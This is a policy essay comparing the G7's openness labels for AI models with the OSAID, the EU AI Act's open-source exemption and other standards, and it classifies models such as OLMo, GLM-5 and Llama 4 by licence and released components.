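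The Vision has four principles. Communities of developers and users should shape what openness means. Openness is a spectrum, so people should say how open a model is. Openness depends on five elements: the four components a developer can release and any use restrictions. People should describe models with accurate labels. At a minimum, anyone who calls an AI "open" should state which components are available and whether restrictions apply. A company that announces only that "our new model is open" would need to add, for example, that it publishes the weights and deployment code under Apache 2.0 but not the training code or data.

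The G7 ministers call the Vision a "non-binding reference" and leave national laws as they are. No developer has to use the labels, and the ministers assigned nobody to check them.

They are also more specific about the benefits of openness than about its risks. They cite OECD work on benefits such as value for money and less dependence on outside suppliers, but mention dual-use concerns and security flaws without suggesting how to weigh them. They ask for future work on the risks of AI that is "not fully open", including malicious use. This wording is odd, because publishing the training data along with dangerous weights wouldn't make the weights safer.

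### Four labels and one decisive licence term

| Label | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | All of it, or a description of any part the developer cannot share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
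| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

The two lower labels require the same files and differ only in whether use restrictions are allowed. Suppose a developer publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and calls it Open Weights AI. If the developer had added one sentence forbidding the model's use for biological weapons, the correct label would be Weights Available AI. A ban on commercial use or on customers in one country would have the same effect, because the ministers treat commercial, geographical and use-case restrictions alike.

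A use restriction also outweighs any amount of disclosure. BigScience released BLOOM with its data and code, but the licence bans some uses, so the only label that fits is Weights Available AI. The same label covers models whose developers disclose nothing about training. The ministers call openness a spectrum, yet their labels don't reflect BigScience's release of its data. BigScience could still follow the fourth principle and list the components, which would be more informative to readers than the label.

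Even the lowest label on the scale requires weights, so a model whose weights are withheld has no label, whether its developer was worried about biological weapons or wanted to protect its sales. A model whose weights are promised but not yet published has no label either, which can matter for months. In September, RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) reported that Chinese developers typically published weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model or making it available, while American developers often took a hundred days or more, if they published them at all.

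Gated downloads are harder to classify. The ministers want developers to be transparent about "access conditions", but none of the labels specifies who must be able to download the files. A developer that sent a model's weights to 50 approved laboratories under Apache 2.0 could argue that the model was Open Weights AI, although most people couldn't get the weights.

### OLMo, GLM-5, Llama 4 and GPT-6 Astra

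OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, has the best claim to the top label. According to the French technology site Clubic, the institute publishes the weights, training code and data, and licenses the models under Apache 2.0. A strict reader might still object that the top label also requires an open-source licence for the data, which someone who collects text from the web may have no right to grant.

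Z.AI's GLM-5 is Open Weights AI. Its MIT licence has no use restrictions, but Clubic lists GLM-5 among the models whose developers release the finished product without the process that made it.

Meta's Llama 4 is Weights Available AI. Its terms contain all three kinds of restriction the G7 lists: commercial (the 700-million-user clause), geographical (the EU exclusion) and use-case (the bans on harmful uses). Llama 4 would keep this label if Meta removed any one or two of the three kinds.

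OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has no label, because OpenAI offers it only as a service.

A developer's name is a poor guide to a model's label. Meta's Muse Glimmer belongs in Open Weights AI and Muse Spark Open in Weights Available AI, while Muse Wonder has no label. Catalogues can also be wrong. Clubic found one that listed Mistral Large 4 under Apache 2.0 and gave the date of a preview that had no licence. The French company Mistral released the weights on 29 October under a modified MIT licence that requires businesses offering the model as a service to have a commercial agreement, so anyone who relied on the catalogue would have chosen the wrong label.

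Some licences don't fit either of the lower labels neatly. The ministers define an open-source licence as one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution "without restrictions", and refer readers to lists kept by the Open Source Initiative and the GNU project. In August, the Linux Foundation asked the initiative to approve OpenMDW, its permissive licence for model materials. RedMonk reported that the discussion had passed 90 messages and that objections to the licence's definitions, and to the events that end a user's rights, might prevent its approval. OpenMDW already covers 19 Nvidia models. If the initiative rejects the licence, a strict reader would deny those models the Open Weights AI label. They wouldn't fit the Weights Available AI label either, because it is for licences that restrict use and OpenMDW doesn't.

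### RedMonk's count of 68 models

Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk applied the labels within days of their publication. In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, he classified 28 of 68 sampled models as closed, 20 as Open Weights AI and 20 as Weights Available AI. None qualified as Open Source AI, with or without open data.

He had put most of the sample together in May for RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), which investigated how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. He therefore needed models with published scores on the same tests, and tests old enough to show a trend. That survey included 42 models from the United States, 64% of them closed, and 17 from China, none of them closed. He added a few more models before applying the G7 labels.

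He left out OLMo and Pythia, which come with data, code and weights, because they weren't competitive with the others. His count of zero therefore applies only to the leading models. Some of them came close to qualifying. IBM documented its training in detail but didn't publish the code, and DeepSeek published code for only parts of its training.

According to The DropTimes' *Editor's Pick*, the Institute of Foundation Models released six models called K2 Horizon with weights, code, intermediate versions, and either the training data or a detailed account of how it was made. These models might now also qualify for one of the top two labels if their licence is open source and the institute withheld only data it couldn't share.

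The even split between the lower labels also depends on the sample. The catalogue that Clubic used had licence information for 68 ranked open-weight models in November (coincidentally the same number as RedMonk's). Of these, 47 (about 69%) were under Apache 2.0 or MIT. *Open Source AI Discovery*, which wasn't confined to leading models, found that these two licences covered only 28% of its sample. More than half of the models in that sample had an unknown licence, so nobody can confidently give them a G7 label.

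O'Grady concluded that the G7 had made the term "open source AI" irrelevant by defining it, because no major competitive model met the definition. He expected "open weights" to become the ordinary term and welcomed this, because companies could benefit from the good reputation of the word "open" without weakening what "open source" means for software. The Open Source Initiative, by contrast, hopes the Vision will bring more certainty about open-source AI.

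A category can be useful even if no model belongs to it. If a city wants to investigate how a model ranks housing applications, it can ask for Open Source AI with Open Data, and suppliers will know what they would have to publish to win the contract. But most buyers care more about how well a model works, and if they are satisfied with Open Weights AI, developers will have little reason to publish more.

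### Should a standard measure completeness or harm?

The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation promotes, has 17 components and is more detailed than the G7's labels. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the framework sorts models into three tiers according to which components their developers have released under open licences. A researcher who wants to follow how a model changed during training would prefer this framework because it includes weights saved partway through, which the G7's labels don't. A company choosing a model to summarise its meetings would probably be content with the G7's five elements.

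Both designs measure how much a developer has released and on what terms. If someone published every component of a model that helped novices make viruses, the model would reach the top of both scales.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance also considers harm when it certifies open-source software, data and other digital resources that contribute to the United Nations' development goals. In the United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) list "privacy by design" and "do no harm" among the safeguards that certification typically requires. Linåker and colleagues add that the Alliance's definition of open-source AI calls for evidence of ethical use cases and evidence that the system doesn't depend on a particular platform or technology.

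The digital public goods standard makes developers account for their own conduct, whereas a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) restricts what users may do. Suppose a charity builds a model that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. To have it certified, the charity would have to explain how it protected the patients' records and what it had done to prevent harm. It couldn't leave the problem to users by giving them a list of banned uses, because a digital public good must also be open source, and so free of such restrictions.

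In a foreword to the report, the university's rector writes that no AI system has yet been formally recognised as a digital public good, although work to adapt the standard is under way. In another foreword, officials of the Asian Development Bank, which paid for the study, warn that requiring fully open data and weights could create risks of misuse and so conflict with the principles behind the certificate.

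Stinckwich and colleagues recommend using the Model Openness Framework to assess openness, and a separate annex with a few compulsory indicators to assess public value and risk. That is better than a combined score, in which a developer could make up for a poor safety assessment by publishing more files. But the Alliance can only check what the developer did, and withdrawing the certificate won't stop somebody else from later retraining the tuberculosis model for another purpose.

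### Where "open source" changes a developer's legal duties

The EU AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt some providers of open-source models from some of these obligations. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

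An exempt developer doesn't have to maintain technical documentation for regulators or prepare documentation for companies that build the model into their products. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't need to appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission (2025) explains that these two requirements remain because an open-source release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data or how the developer respected copyright.

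The exemption doesn't require training code or full training data. A model that the G7 would call Open Weights AI can therefore count as open source under the AI Act but not under the OSAID.

No developer gets the exemption for a model with systemic risk, however open the release is. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations), and the Commission can designate other models. The developer then has every duty that the exemption would have removed, plus a duty to assess and reduce the systemic risks. If a laboratory released two models under Apache 2.0 and only the second passed the threshold, only the first would get the exemption. European lawmakers used openness to decide how much paperwork a developer owes, and a separate test to decide which models need more scrutiny for danger.

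### Does the Commission allow safety restrictions?

The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, begin much like the OSAID. The licence should let people use the model without restrictions, other than requirements to give attribution or to share the model on the same or comparable terms. If any of the four rights is missing, the licence isn't free and open source under the Act.

However, the Commission allows some terms that the Open Source Initiative rejects. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024, updated since the guidelines appeared), developers may include "safety-oriented" terms that "reasonably restrict usage in applications or domains" where the model could pose a significant risk to public interests such as health and security. The Commission's earlier draft didn't allow such terms. LexBlog adds that the restrictions must be proportionate.

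The Commission also lets developers verify users before a download, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

The standards therefore differ on several common terms. The table assumes that the developer meets all the other requirements and, for the EU column, that the model has no systemic risk. The G7 column gives the label for a release of weights and deployment code.

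| Term | OSAID | G7 label | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the original developer | Allowed | Open Weights AI | Allowed |
| Verify your identity before downloading | Probably not allowed | Unclear | Allowed if the check is fair |
| Don't use the model for biological weapons | Not allowed | Weights Available AI | Probably allowed |
| Don't use the model commercially | Not allowed | Weights Available AI | Not allowed |
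| Ask for a separate licence if you have over 700 million users | Not allowed | Weights Available AI | Not allowed |

A developer could thus ban biological weapons in its licence and tell European regulators that its model was open source, while the Open Source Initiative correctly said that it wasn't. The Commission's position makes sense given why lawmakers created the exemption, which is that open models contribute to research and that published weights and information make them transparent. A narrow ban on weapons hardly affects the research or the transparency.

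It is less clear how the Commission would treat an ordinary RAIL licence. BigScience's list bans medical advice, which could endanger people's health, but it also bans undisclosed machine-generated text, which is harder to describe as a significant risk in a particular domain. A developer that wanted the exemption would be safer banning a few specific dangerous uses than adopting the whole RAIL list.

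The guidelines aren't binding, though Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A court could take a stricter view of what counts as a free and open-source licence, so a developer that relies on the safety allowance takes some risk.

### American measures on open models

The United States has nothing comparable in force. Congressman Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Department of Commerce to promote American open models, partly by identifying barriers to their use and working with companies. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 27 August 2026. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) announced on 1 September that a House subcommittee had passed it, sending it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. It still needs approval from that committee, both houses of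 Congress and the president.

Other American politicians were considering the opposite policy. After the release of Kimi K3 in July, the White House and Congress discussed several proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Laws that subsidise or restrict these models would need to define which ones they cover. If Congress subsidised "open" models without a definition, a company could apply for the subsidy with a licence that forbids its rivals to use the model. A university couldn't be sure whether an undefined restriction on "open-weight" models covered weights it shared with two partner laboratories.

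The federal government has tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, but its voluntary review apparently leaves such models out, as MacCarthy noted. An openness label can't make up for missing tests, because it contains no information about what a model can do.

### What buyers and regulators can do with a label

A shared vocabulary is most useful in contracts. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026) advises companies to list the open-weight models they use, record each licence and sort the models by G7 label. A company that finds Weights Available AI in its products then knows to ask a lawyer about the restrictions. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that custom licences often contain elaborate restrictions that are hard to interpret, and that they carry a legal risk that real open-source licences don't.

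The contract has to specify whose definition it uses. Fontana's minimum for "open source AI" is that the weights have an open-source licence and any software is also open source. GLM-5 could meet that test. The G7 would call it Open Weights AI, and the OSAID would require training code and data information as well. If a hospital's tender specifies only "an open-source model", three suppliers could in good faith offer quite different things. If it specifies the G7's "Open Source AI", a supplier that withholds its training code knows it can't bid.

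Precise labels also make open washing easier to prove. A company that calls a restricted model open can now reply that nobody agrees on what the word means. It couldn't use that defence if it had advertised the model as Open Weights AI, because anyone could find the restriction in the licence. However, Clubic notes that the Open Source Initiative doesn't certify models, and that lists of models that comply with its definition are only assessments. The G7 has no certifier either, so customers, journalists and competitors would have to catch false claims, and a regulator or court would have to punish them under some other law.

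A government can also use a definition to decide who qualifies for an exemption or a grant, as the EU does. It should be careful about rewarding developers for moving up the G7's list. The ministers ordered the labels from most to least open, which people could easily mistake for a ranking from best to worst. A funder that paid more for each higher label would encourage a biology laboratory to publish hazardous measurements that it could lawfully share but would rather withhold. The funder could avoid this by paying for the openness it needs and allowing exceptions for dangerous material.

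### What nobody can read off a label

Two models can both qualify as Open Weights AI even if only one gives novices real help with a pathogen. To tell them apart, someone has to test them and decide how much help is too much. The G7 ministers didn't propose a threshold, and the Open Source Initiative has never claimed that its definition contains one.

Openness labels also don't settle who should decide whether to publish a model. In most cases the developer now decides alone. A government could require tests before release, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants, or an outside body could review the results. The labels would work equally well under any of these arrangements, because people apply them after the release.

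Özcan and colleagues complain that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has established how to release a model safely. They propose their own tiers to govern whether, when and how developers release powerful models with open weights. A regulator could use those tiers alongside the G7's. The regulator might put a model in a high-risk tier and require strong evidence of safety before release, and the developer could then use a G7 label to describe what it published.

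Liability also needs separate rules. If someone removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, and another person uses it to attack a hospital, the label on the original model doesn't determine who should pay. European law partly addresses this by defining who counts as a provider. In the European Commission's view, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who did it would probably have no provider's duties under this guide, even though the change could be very dangerous.

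A label also cannot enforce a licence. When a developer correctly describes its model as Weights Available AI, users learn that restrictions exist, but the label doesn't help the developer find people who break them.

### The case for keeping several definitions

*We Shouldn’t Have One Definition To AI Open Source Models*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that it is too early for a single standard. While the industry is young, it says, a range of definitions lets developers release models in different ways, so everyone can learn which safety measures work, when to restrict weights and which arrangements can pay for themselves. The article accepts that lawmakers will eventually need a uniform definition.

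Developers should experiment with different kinds of release, but they don't need several meanings of "open source" for that. Under the G7's labels, one company can publish everything, another can ban some uses and a third can offer only a hosted service. Common names would help people learn from the results. To find out whether use restrictions reduce misuse, a researcher would have to compare restricted models with unrestricted ones, which is harder if developers call both kinds "open".

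The article's summary also contains an example of the confusion, because it claims that the OSAID requires developers to share their training data. Lawmakers already need a definition, because the EU's exemption has been in force since August 2025.

A better argument for having more than one standard is that they do different jobs. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a legal blog post from before the Commission's guidelines, compares the OSAID's training-data requirements with the less detailed summary that the AI Act mandates. The Act governs access to the European market, while the OSAID is a strict standard for developers who want to call a release open source. The post therefore predicts that the two will coexist without friction.

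The European Commission has good reasons to let a developer skip some paperwork when its licence contains a narrow weapons ban, and the Open Source Initiative has good reasons to reject the same licence. The different requirements seem right, but calling both tests "open source" causes confusion when a developer passes one and fails the other. European lawmakers could have avoided this by calling theirs something like "published-weights exemption".

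Even careful writers can use "open weight" inconsistently. In its May survey, RedMonk used the term for models with use restrictions and "fully open" for models under open-source licences. A few weeks later it adopted the G7's terms, in which "Open Weights AI" means the models without restrictions. A reader of both articles could easily have put Llama in the wrong group.
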